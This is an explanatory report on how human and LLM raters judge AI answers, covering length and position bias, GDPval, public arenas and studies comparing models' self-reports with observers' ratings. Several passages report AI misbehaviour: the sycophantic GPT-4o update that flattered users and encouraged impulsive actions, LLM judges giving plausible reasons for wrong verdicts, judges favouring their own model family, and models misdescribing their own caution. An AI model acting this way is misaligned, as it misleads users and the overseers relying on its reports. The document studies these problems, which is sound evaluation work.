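A hospital must still either release the answer or withhold it, so it needs a rule for turning the distribution of ratings into a decision. Suppose three independent clinicians each catch 70% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones.

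| Rule | Unsafe answers held back | Safe answers held back |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three flag it | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| Anyone flags it | 97.3% | 27.1% |

A majority vote would be reasonable if a mistake only made a leaflet slightly confusing. For advice on infant drug doses, it may well be worth holding back a quarter of the safe answers to stop nearly all the unsafe ones. The hospital needs the individual ratings to make this choice, but it should choose the rule before seeing them so that it can't pick one that releases the answers it already likes.

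## How rater bias affects comparisons between systems

Rater bias can change which system ranks first when one system's outputs have more of a trait raters favour, such as length. Researchers can estimate this advantage and subtract it, but they may also subtract real quality.

### From choices to system scores

When raters choose between two outputs, researchers usually turn the choices into a score for each system with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength, θ, and the chance that raters choose system A over system B depends only on the two strengths:

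P(A beats B) = exp(θA) / (exp(θA) + exp(θB))

The log-odds of A winning, ln[P / (1 − P)], are then θA − θB. A 60% win rate means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so A is 0.405 stronger than B. If B also beats system C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69.2% of the time. Researchers can therefore rank systems that raters have never compared directly. With many systems, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

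Raters' choices don't always fit this model. They might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of strengths can produce. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute guide to checking human and automated graders, estimates a separate preference for each pair of systems, which would reveal such a cycle.

Researchers can add terms for bias to the same equation:

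log-odds of choosing the first output = θ(first) − θ(second) + p + b × d

Here p is the raters' general tendency to choose whichever output comes first, d is the number of extra words in the first output, and b is how much each extra word improves its chances.

Suppose that A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, which is log-odds of 0.405, and that its answers average 300 words longer. If the fitted model estimates that every 100 extra words add 0.1 to the log-odds of winning, A's extra length accounts for 0.3. Subtracting this leaves 0.105, or a win rate of about 52.6%. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about three percentage points, so A's remaining lead could easily be due to chance.

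The data must include pairs in which system B's answer is longer than system A's. If A's answer is always longer by about the same amount, a preference for A and a preference for long answers predict the same choices, and no calculation can separate them.

### When a length correction removes quality

The correction is fair if A's extra 300 words are padding. But suppose A's answers about feverish babies are longer because they list the signs that mean a parent should go to hospital. If raters prefer A because of that list, the correction will attribute part of that preference to length and remove credit that A earned. In Rwanda, doctors marked down other practitioners' short answers largely because the answers left things out, so a length correction there would have hidden a real fault.

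The 52.6% is an estimate of how often A would win if both systems wrote equally long answers. This is useful to a developer who can shorten A's answers. A clinic choosing between A and B as they are needs to know whether the extra words help patients, and neither figure shows this. Researchers should publish both figures and also have an editor cut the padding from a sample of A's answers without removing any information. If raters still prefer A's shortened answers to B's, A's answers probably contain better information.

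### Length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much lawyers' choices depend on the length of an answer. They had 51 practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate, so the researchers knew which answer was meant to be better.

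When the lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with a rubric instead, the higher-level answer came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing was also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison against 4.7 minutes per rubric score. However, the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers may have been favouring length when they compared answers.

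The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had Claude write a longer version of the weaker one at its original quality. If the weaker answer had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one, the new version was about 400 words longer.

| Comparison | Judgments | Chose the excellent answer when it was longer | Chose it when it was shorter |
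|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. On that assumption, if both answers had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57.0% of the time. Length would then account for about 66% of the excellent answer's original lead over 50%, though the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 43% to 94%.

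This share isn't necessarily bias. Yang and colleagues point out that longer legal work may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting an answer can change more than its length. Having Claude also rewrite some weaker answers at their original length would have shown how much the rewriting itself mattered.

Two other results suggest that the lawyers were partly using length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% of the time when it was largest. If they had been rewarding the extra content, a much larger gap should have produced a clearer preference. They also can't have read everything closely. Judging by the published gaps and ratios, the three answers in a typical task totalled roughly 4,500 words. At about two minutes for each of the three comparisons, the lawyers would have had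 to read nearly 800 words a minute, even if they spent no time thinking.

LLM judges favour longer answers too. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 LLM judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the LLM judges in 64.9%. For overall quality, the gap between the LLM judges and the annotators was almost zero when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

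The human figure matters as a baseline because the longer answer may often be the better one. The difference between the annotators' 60.2% and the judges' 64.9% is about 0.2 in log-odds, which would be enough to turn an even contest into 55% to 45% in favour of a system that always wrote more. If the annotators were also biased towards length, the judges' true bias would be larger. But judges differ a lot in how much length sways them, as they did in Rwanda.

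### Position

The evidence here on position bias in human raters is weak. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators preferred answer A to answer B in 58% to 64% of judgments, excluding ties, on every criterion except safety. This would suggest bias if the order was random, but it could also happen if the stronger systems' answers usually came first. The Lagos lay panel's choices are also hard to interpret, because the order of the answers may have been fixed.

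The evidence for LLM judges is much better because Mikhailov and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. A judge without position bias would give the same verdict on a pair in both orders, apart from some noise.

| LLM judge | Chose the first answer in both orders | Chose the second answer in both orders | Kept its verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
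| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 21.9% | 3.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose whichever answer came first in almost half of the comparisons. Qwen3-32B had no clear lean towards either position, but swapping the answers still changed about a third of its verdicts. A test that only counted how often a judge chose each position would have missed this. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM judges for translation, therefore measures consistency after a swap separately from how often a judge chooses each position. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent, so researchers should run the swap on whichever judge they plan to use.

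### Presentation and GDPval

Blinding should prevent raters from favouring a system by name, but presentation can still influence them and may even reveal which system produced the work. Both problems arose in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's large test of professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, registered nurses and nurse practitioners, compared work by AI models with work by other professionals. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Most tasks call for a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

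The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the main results come from a published subset of 220, five for each occupation. For each task, graders from the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, against two minutes for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Each model produced three outputs for every task, and three people graded each output.

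Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons. This is further from parity than it seems, because ties count in the model's favour. For example, two equally good competitors that always tied would each score 100%.

The nursing results are based on only five tasks for registered nurses, with nine comparisons each, or 45 comparisons per model. A model that happened to suit one of the five tasks would gain up to 20 percentage points. The tasks also cover only work that nurses can do on a computer, so a good result is some evidence of how well a model produces nurses' documents but little evidence about bedside care.

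The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. If models and professionals won equally often and never tied, chance agreement would be 50%, and 71% would be equivalent to a kappa of about 0.42. However, the average includes weak models, for which chance agreement is higher. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and if it lost all the others, two graders guessing at those rates would agree 78% of the time. Chance probably explains part of why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models.

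A win rate also gives every loss equal weight. When the researchers had other experts review GPT-5's losses, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% were "bad". In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. A hospital would care much more about the catastrophic failures than about narrow losses over wording.

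Formatting affected the graders' judgments. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then told it to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors dropped from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The new instructions also included checking that the work was correct, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

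Whether it is bias to mark down a response for a formatting fault depends on what the comparison is for. A discharge leaflet with its last line cut off is a worse leaflet, and a nurse is right to give it a lower mark. But if the aim is to find out which model knows more about nursing, that lower mark is misleading. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did best on formatting and layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so weighting appearance differently could have changed which of them came first.

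An LLM judge may also see formatting that people don't. OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. The grader lacked some of the fonts in the professionals' files, so it could penalise a professional's work for a layout fault that human graders wouldn't have seen.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but reasonably left the work itself unchanged, since editing it would have altered what they wanted to test. They could have asked graders to guess the source, as the study of messages to therapy patients did.

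The 47.6% figure is for models from 2025 and is now out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, and stronger models have been released since.

### Knowing the source

If raters recognise the source of a response, their bias affects some comparisons more than others. A general distrust of AI would lower a chatbot's scores relative to a nurse's, but it would lower two chatbots' scores by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged. A comparison between two chatbots can still be biased if raters recognise a particular company's style and have opinions about that company.

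Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, studied the effect of blinding by comparing expert physicians' blinded and unblinded assessments of AI responses to complex medical dilemmas. A press release of the same title from MedINT (2026), whose clinical team collaborated on the study, reports that AI models often missed important clinical details. The release gives no figure for how much blinding changed the ratings, so it provides no evidence that knowing a response's source raised or lowered its rating.

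A randomised study in October 2026 found no sign of rater bias. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the AI's recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a human specialist.

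This is evidence against a large general prejudice for or against AI among such physicians. However, a small bias within the margin of error could still change the order of two systems with similar scores. The result also may not apply to other raters. A physician deciding whether to adopt a specialist's advice has good reason to concentrate on the content, while a rater with hundreds of answers to score may rely more on a label. The Melbourne physicians differed from both because they knew which answers came from their own clinic's nurses. Hiding the source takes little effort, so researchers should keep doing it.

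Removing labels may not be enough to prevent bias in LLM judges. When Mikhailov and colleagues tested LLM judges for a preference for answers from their own model family, most showed it.

### Confident tone

MedINT also reports that physicians' satisfaction with AI answers didn't correlate with factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness. Some answers sounded authoritative but cited unrelated literature or misread laboratory values. If this is right, satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to choose between medical systems.

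MedINT sells software that helps clinicians check the sources behind AI recommendations, so it benefits from this conclusion. The result also doesn't show that confidence caused the satisfaction, since the physicians might have liked the answers for their clarity or length. A proper test would show some physicians a confident version of an answer and others a hedged version of the same answer. It should include both correct and incorrect answers, because confidence is a fault only when the evidence doesn't support it.

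LLM judges create a related problem for their supervisors because they write plausible reasons for wrong verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people judges' explanations without the answers and asked which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge disagreed with the human annotator, readers identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the annotator's from only 2%. A supervisor who checks only whether the explanation supports the verdict will therefore approve most of these mistakes.

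### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Flattery differs from the other biases because it influences the person in the conversation. A nurse who reads someone else's chat with an AI isn't being complimented, so she may notice flattery that the user enjoyed.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

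Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

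OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company's release checks also included no specific evaluation for sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI then relied partly on users' approval to justify releasing the model.

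A larger A/B test wouldn't have solved this, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that users share. But one case doesn't prove that experts' misgivings should always prevail. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI didn't say how often in its account. A reasonable policy would be to delay an update and investigate when testers have such doubts. In this case, they could have looked for conversations in which the user was wrong and checked whether the model said so.

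### Who votes on public arenas

Public arenas also depend on users' preferences. On the best known, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers rank the models with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from the votes. Arenas often present these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points, and the length-corrected 52.6% is a lead of about 18.

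Anyone can vote on the site, so the voters are self-selected. In a 2024 paper, its founders said they expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Such voters can judge whether an answer is clear or whether their code runs, but few could spot a wrong drug dose for an infant.

Even if some clinicians vote, their votes hardly affect the overall ranking. If 2% of votes come from clinicians with clinical questions, who choose model A over model B 30% of the time, and everyone else chooses A 55% of the time, A's overall win rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 55% = 54.5%. A hospital that goes by the overall ranking would choose A, even though clinicians prefer B by more than two to one.

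Developers can also build models to suit the voters. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, reached second place in the arena. The publicly released version later ranked far lower. The arena's organisers had already tried to reduce such effects in 2024 by adding terms for length and for formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists, to their ranking model. They found that length mattered most. Like any such correction, this one may also remove real differences in quality, and it does not correct for flattery.

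### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy for position bias is to swap the order of the answers. An LLM judge can compare each pair twice, once in each order, and researchers can count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Human raters may remember their first verdict, so it is better to show each order to different people.

Choosing the order at random for each comparison takes less work, but it doesn't remove every effect of position bias. Suppose system A would win 60% of the time without position bias, and raters have a strong preference for the first answer, worth 1.0 in log-odds. A then wins 80.3% of the time when it comes first and 35.5% when it comes second, for an average of 57.9%. The bias no longer favours either system, but it makes the better one look slightly less good than it is.

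Matching lengths is harder. Researchers can ask both systems for answers of about 200 words, but some questions need more, and a system that writes good long answers may write poor short ones. Reversing the lengths, as in JudgmentBench, is more useful for measuring how much length affects raters than for ranking the systems fairly.

Asking raters about each quality separately also helps. Mikhailov and colleagues found that in 10.2% of comparisons, annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. In a translation study by Gao and colleagues, an automatic measure ranked one system among the best, but an LLM judge that rated faithfulness to the original separately placed it fifth out of six. The study's human raters agreed well on faithfulness (kappa of 0.66 for English to Chinese and 0.81 for Russian to Chinese) but less well on style (0.57 and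 0.62).

Asking an LLM judge to give reasons is less dependable. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, it slightly improved agreement with people when the judge considered all the criteria together, but slightly reduced agreement when the judge considered them one at a time.

Finally, researchers can estimate bias separately for each rater. Dubois and colleagues give every rater their own value of b, the preference for longer answers, and assume that these values vary around a group average. A rater with few judgments gets an estimate close to that average, while one with many can depart from it. Researchers can then see whether everyone slightly prefers long answers or a few people strongly prefer them. The same approach can separate general strictness from other disagreement. In one of their examples, Krippendorff's alpha was negative until they removed each grader's average strictness, then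 rose substantially. They use simulated data throughout, which shows that the calculations can work but doesn't measure how large these biases are in real panels.

Accounting for individual raters can also change how certain a result looks. In JudgmentBench, reversing the lengths reduced the excellent answer's win rate by 26.7 percentage points. If all the judgments in the two sets of 300 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 19 to 34 points. But they came from only 12 lawyers, so Yang and colleagues resampled by lawyer rather than by individual judgment. Their interval is about twice as wide, from 11 to 41 points. Length still has a clear effect, but the effect might be much smaller or larger with another 12 lawyers.

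These models can correct only for features that researchers have thought to measure. Researchers can easily count words, but to correct for flattery they must first suspect that it affects ratings and then label the answers for it.

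## How AI self-reports compare with what observers see

Evaluation would be much cheaper if developers could ask a model whether it flatters users or writes too much, instead of paying people to read its answers. This works only if the model's statements match what observers find. Researchers have to check each of the three main kinds of self-report against different evidence.

| Self-report | Example of a question | What researchers can compare it with |
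|---|---|---|
| Description of habits | Do you give more background than users ask for? | Observers' ratings of many of the model's answers |
| Grade for one answer | Is the answer you gave correct? | Other graders' verdicts on the same answer |
| Confidence | How likely is this answer to be correct? | How often answers with that stated confidence are correct |

A model may not be equally good at grading answers and describing its own habits. It can see the answer it is grading, but when it fills in a questionnaire about its habits, it usually has no record of its earlier conversations to consult.

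### How well people judge themselves

People are only moderately good at describing themselves, so perfect agreement would be too strict a standard for AI. The meta-analysis *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009) compared employees' ratings of their own work with their supervisors' ratings. Across 115 samples totalling 37,752 people, the correlation was 0.22, or 0.34 after correction for unreliable ratings. In Western samples, employees also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation higher than their supervisors did. Employees and supervisors must also have disagreed about who worked well, because raising every self-rating by the same amount would not lower the correlation.

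In 1995 the psychologist David Funder described four steps needed to judge a personality trait accurately. Suppose a nurse wants to know whether a colleague is cautious. The colleague must be in a situation where caution would show (relevance), and the nurse must be able to see what the colleague does (availability), notice it (detection) and interpret it correctly (utilisation). Funder suggested that traits are easier to judge when they show in outward behaviour and when people attach little social value to them, since people try to hide behaviour that others would condemn. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, used his model to organise research on 44,178 people whom others had rated.

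Crowd workers who read a few of a model's answers are in much the same position as strangers rating a person. According to Connelly and Ones, studies of people who barely know each other generally find a correlation of around 0.30 between self-ratings and others' ratings of extraversion, and slightly less for conscientiousness. For the other broad personality traits, strangers are usually accurate only when researchers set up situations that bring out the relevant behaviour.

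Whether to believe the person or the observer depends on the trait. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people are the best judges of their own hidden traits, such as neuroticism, while others are better judges of traits that are highly valued socially, such as intellect. She tested this on 165 people, each of whom was also rated by four friends and up to four strangers. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's ratings of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality, with some people overestimating themselves and others underestimating themselves. Those close to them were often too generous, but still rated the smartest people above the others.

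Observers are also good at predicting visible behaviour. According to the W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, Kolar and colleagues found in 1996 that acquaintances predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison, including for talkativeness. Yet lay people strongly believe that everyone is the best expert on themselves, as Vazire and Mehl documented in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*.

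Readers can see a model's wordiness or caution in its answers. If the model and its observers disagree about these traits, the evidence about people favours the observers. That evidence can't settle the matter, because a language model doesn't learn to describe itself the way a person does.

### Earlier personality questionnaires

Researchers began by giving language models personality questionnaires written for people. Most of these measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some items, such as whether the respondent can be moody, make little sense for software.

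The answers also depended on how researchers presented the questions. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the answer options in a standard Big Five questionnaire. The weighted kappa between the models' original and new answers was only 0.401. The researchers switched to open-ended questions, which have no options to reorder but need another language model to score the replies.

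Contreras reviews several other difficulties. Dorner and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers became more socially desirable over the course of a questionnaire, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. Li, Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Mixtral-8×7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire but 5 out of 5 when it responded to a described situation.

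A mismatch like Mixtral's could mean that the model's description of itself is wrong, or that extraversion is a poor way to describe how language models differ. Contreras wrote the questionnaire for the 25 models to rule out the second explanation.

### A questionnaire about AI habits

Contreras started with 12 kinds of behaviour that researchers already knew varied between language models, such as flattery, hedging and refusing harmless requests. For each, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The statements describe habits rather than feelings, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras asked each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, as they had in Salecha and colleagues' study.

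Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose scores rise and fall together, and kept 100 of the 240 statements, sorted into five groups. These measure responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers).

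Contreras used four of the 20 user prompts to test each quality. One prompt asked for restaurant recommendations and invited the model to give an opinion but didn't require one. The crowd workers rated each answer they read on all five qualities. The three LLM judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none rated models from its own developer.

| Quality | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Human ratings and LLM judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
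|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

On average, human ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the LLM judges' ratings and only 0.09 with the models' self-reports. The correlation with the LLM judges shows that the human ratings weren't random and that the models differed in ways two separate groups of observers could see. The interval around 0.09 runs from −0.07 to 0.18, so even its upper end is below the 0.22 correlation for employees and their supervisors. That comparison is rough because supervisors know their employees far better than a crowd worker can know a model.

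Disagreement with observers doesn't by itself show that the self-reports were wrong, so Contreras also counted features of the text, which requires no raters. Human ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.44 with the number of words in the models' answers, compared with 0.12 for self-reported verbosity. Self-reported verbosity had a slightly higher correlation, 0.35, with the models' offers to do more than the user had asked. The word counts support the raters more than the questionnaire, although with 25 models the intervals around all these figures are wide.

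### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Random error in the human ratings limits how closely even a perfect self-report could match them. In 1904 Charles Spearman published a way to estimate what the correlation would be without this error. The observed correlation is divided by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

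The models' questionnaire scores hardly changed between runs, so their reliability is close to 1 and makes little difference. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of 0.31, and dividing 0.40 by the square root of 0.31 gives about 0.72. Contreras gives 0.71, presumably from unrounded figures.

With this correction, models appear to describe their own verbosity quite well, but the correction also magnifies the uncertainty. Dividing the ends of the verbosity interval by 0.56 gives a range from about −0.3 to above 1, the maximum possible correlation. The data are therefore compatible with both an excellent match and no match at all. Contreras calculates that reliably confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

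There is some further evidence for verbosity. When Contreras calculated the correlation separately for each of the 20 prompts, the average was 0.22 (p = 0.008). However, that test treats the prompts as independent, although they all use the same 25 self-reports. The correlation was positive for 13 prompts, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. The verbosity group of statements also changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

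### Guardedness

The mismatch between self-reports and observer ratings is most telling for guardedness, because noisy ratings are least likely to explain it there. Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness and also agreed best with the LLM judges on it. Observers could evidently see that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' own descriptions didn't reflect those differences. If anything, models that observers rated as more guarded described themselves as slightly less so.

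The evidence is strongest for guardedness. Correcting the upper ends of the intervals in the same way gives about 0.20 for guardedness, 0.41 for deference and 0.67 for boldness and responsiveness. This is good evidence that models describe their own caution badly, but their self-reports of boldness or responsiveness could still be fairly accurate.

Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers put it slightly below the average model in guardedness, while human raters put it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it 1.98 standard deviations below average, but raters found it slightly more guarded than average. A developer who wanted a less cautious model and chose Claude because of its answers would probably have been disappointed.

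Contreras suggests that training attaches more value to caution than to length, so models describe themselves as careful however they behave. This would resemble the difficulty people have in judging themselves on socially valued traits. Claude's answers don't fit this explanation well, because they made it look less careful than it was. Developers also train models not to refuse harmless requests, so some models may look better if they say they are not very guarded.

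A count of refusal phrases slightly weakens the guardedness result. Contreras found that phrases typical of refusals were less common in models that people rated as more guarded (a correlation of −0.42), but more common in models that reported being more guarded (+0.39). Contreras discarded the count because it disagreed with the human ratings, which is awkward because those ratings are also used to test the accuracy of the self-reports. The count was probably a bad measure, since it didn't match the LLM judges' ratings either (0.05). But people may also have been responding to something other than refusals, and testing the models on prompts that give them clear reasons to refuse would help settle this.

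### When self-reports match LLM judges better than people

The models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The higher correlation with LLM judges might arise because language models share an idea of what a good assistant is like, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. A developer who checked self-reports only against LLM judges would conclude that the questionnaire worked well.

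Contreras tested whether self-reports correlate with judges' ratings because both reflect superficial features. The correlation rose to 0.67 after statistical adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features don't explain it.

The statistical evidence for a shared bias is still weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Contreras acknowledges that this is a single uncorrected test. Such a difference could have appeared on any of five qualities, and five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 23% of the time.

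Contreras also asked whether a single common cause could explain all three correlations. If self-reports, judges and people all reflect a model's true responsiveness, each with some error, the correlation between self-reports and people should be at least the product of the other two, 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but the 95% interval for the shortfall includes zero, so the data from only 25 models do not rule out a common cause.

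The comparison also put human ratings at a disadvantage, because people rated many fewer answers than the LLM judges did and chance therefore had more influence on their averages. Correcting for the unreliability of the human ratings raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.26, which closes some of the gap. A fairer comparison would use only the 300 answers that both people and LLM judges rated. For the other four qualities, self-reports matched the LLM judges poorly too, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.20, so judges do not generally confirm what models say about themselves.

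### How far the result extends

The 25 models aren't 25 independent cases, because they come from 17 developers and models from the same developer share training data and methods. Contreras's conclusions didn't change when any one developer was left out, but this can't show whether models from other developers, or later models from the same developers, would do better.

Twenty prompts are also a small sample of how people use chatbots. A model might accurately report that it refuses ambiguous requests and still seem unguarded if only a few prompts are ambiguous. When Contreras used only the four prompts intended for each quality, the average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was 0.01, but these sets had too few ratings to be conclusive.

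A model may answer survey questions differently from how it answers users, in which case a mismatch between its self-reports and observers' ratings is partly an effect of the format. Contreras found direct evidence that format matters. Statements and scenarios covering the same 12 kinds of behaviour produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Asking about the same habit in a different way gave a different result, which is reason to doubt the questionnaire even before comparing it with behaviour. Contreras compared only the statements with human ratings, so a questionnaire made of scenarios might do better or worse. Until someone shows that one of these formats works, Contreras's advice to judge models by rated samples of their behaviour is sound.

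### Self-reports from models playing a role

Some psychological questionnaires have two matching forms, one for the person and one for an observer. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) used one to test language models playing people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Because both forms use the same scale, from 0 to 36, the study could compare the scores directly as well as their rank order.

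Seven models each wrote a first-person account of a working day and then filled in the self-report form. Three LLM judges read each account, without seeing the instructions, and filled in the observer form. In a default condition, the models received no description of a person to play.

| Instructions to the model | Average self-report | Average observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 14.70 | 2.19 |
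| Low symptoms | 1.22 | 0.35 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.50 | 15.60 |
| High symptoms | 29.00 | 20.00 |

When the models were given instructions, their self-reports ranked the three roles in the same order as observers did. This is a much closer match than Contreras found, but it doesn't mean that these models knew themselves better. Their instructions specified which symptoms to have, and they could use that text both to write the story and to fill in the form, whereas Contreras's models had no such description to copy.

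Without instructions, the self-reports were more than 12 points above the observers' ratings. It is hard to say which were right. A language model has no working day, so its self-report may have no correct answer to match. The observers saw only what the story mentioned, and a story that doesn't mention lost keys or missed deadlines isn't evidence that its narrator never has any. In Funder's terms, the relevant behaviour may not have been available to the observers.

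The observers in this study were language models, so their ratings need checking too. Five psychologists rated 20 of the stories, and their average scores agreed very closely with the LLM judges' (ICC = 0.95). However, 18 of the 20 stories came from the three roles, whose symptoms differed very widely, and such differences raise an ICC. Only two came from the default condition, where self-reports and observer ratings differed most.

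In a second experiment, the models talked with a neutral partner for 18 turns and filled in the form after turns 6, 12 and 18. Self-reports for the high-symptom role rose by 0.20 points between the first and last check, while observer ratings fell by 3.50. For the moderate role, self-reports didn't change and observer ratings fell by 2.40. Observer ratings for the high-symptom role fell by 5.50 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher who checked only the self-reports would have thought that all the models were still playing their roles as well as at the start.

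Part of this decline came from the topics of conversation. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five models play students with the same range of symptoms. In open conversation, the observed symptoms again faded while the self-reports held steady. Fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, where a student's attention problems are likely to come up, removed up to 97% of the decline. The models could still show the symptoms but did so less when nobody raised a relevant subject.

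If a prompt gives a model no occasion to be cautious or bold, observers can't learn much about those habits from the answer. The reliable human ratings of guardedness suggest that Contreras's 20 prompts did bring out differences in caution, but a larger set with several clear occasions for each habit would test self-reports more fairly.

### Models that grade their own answers

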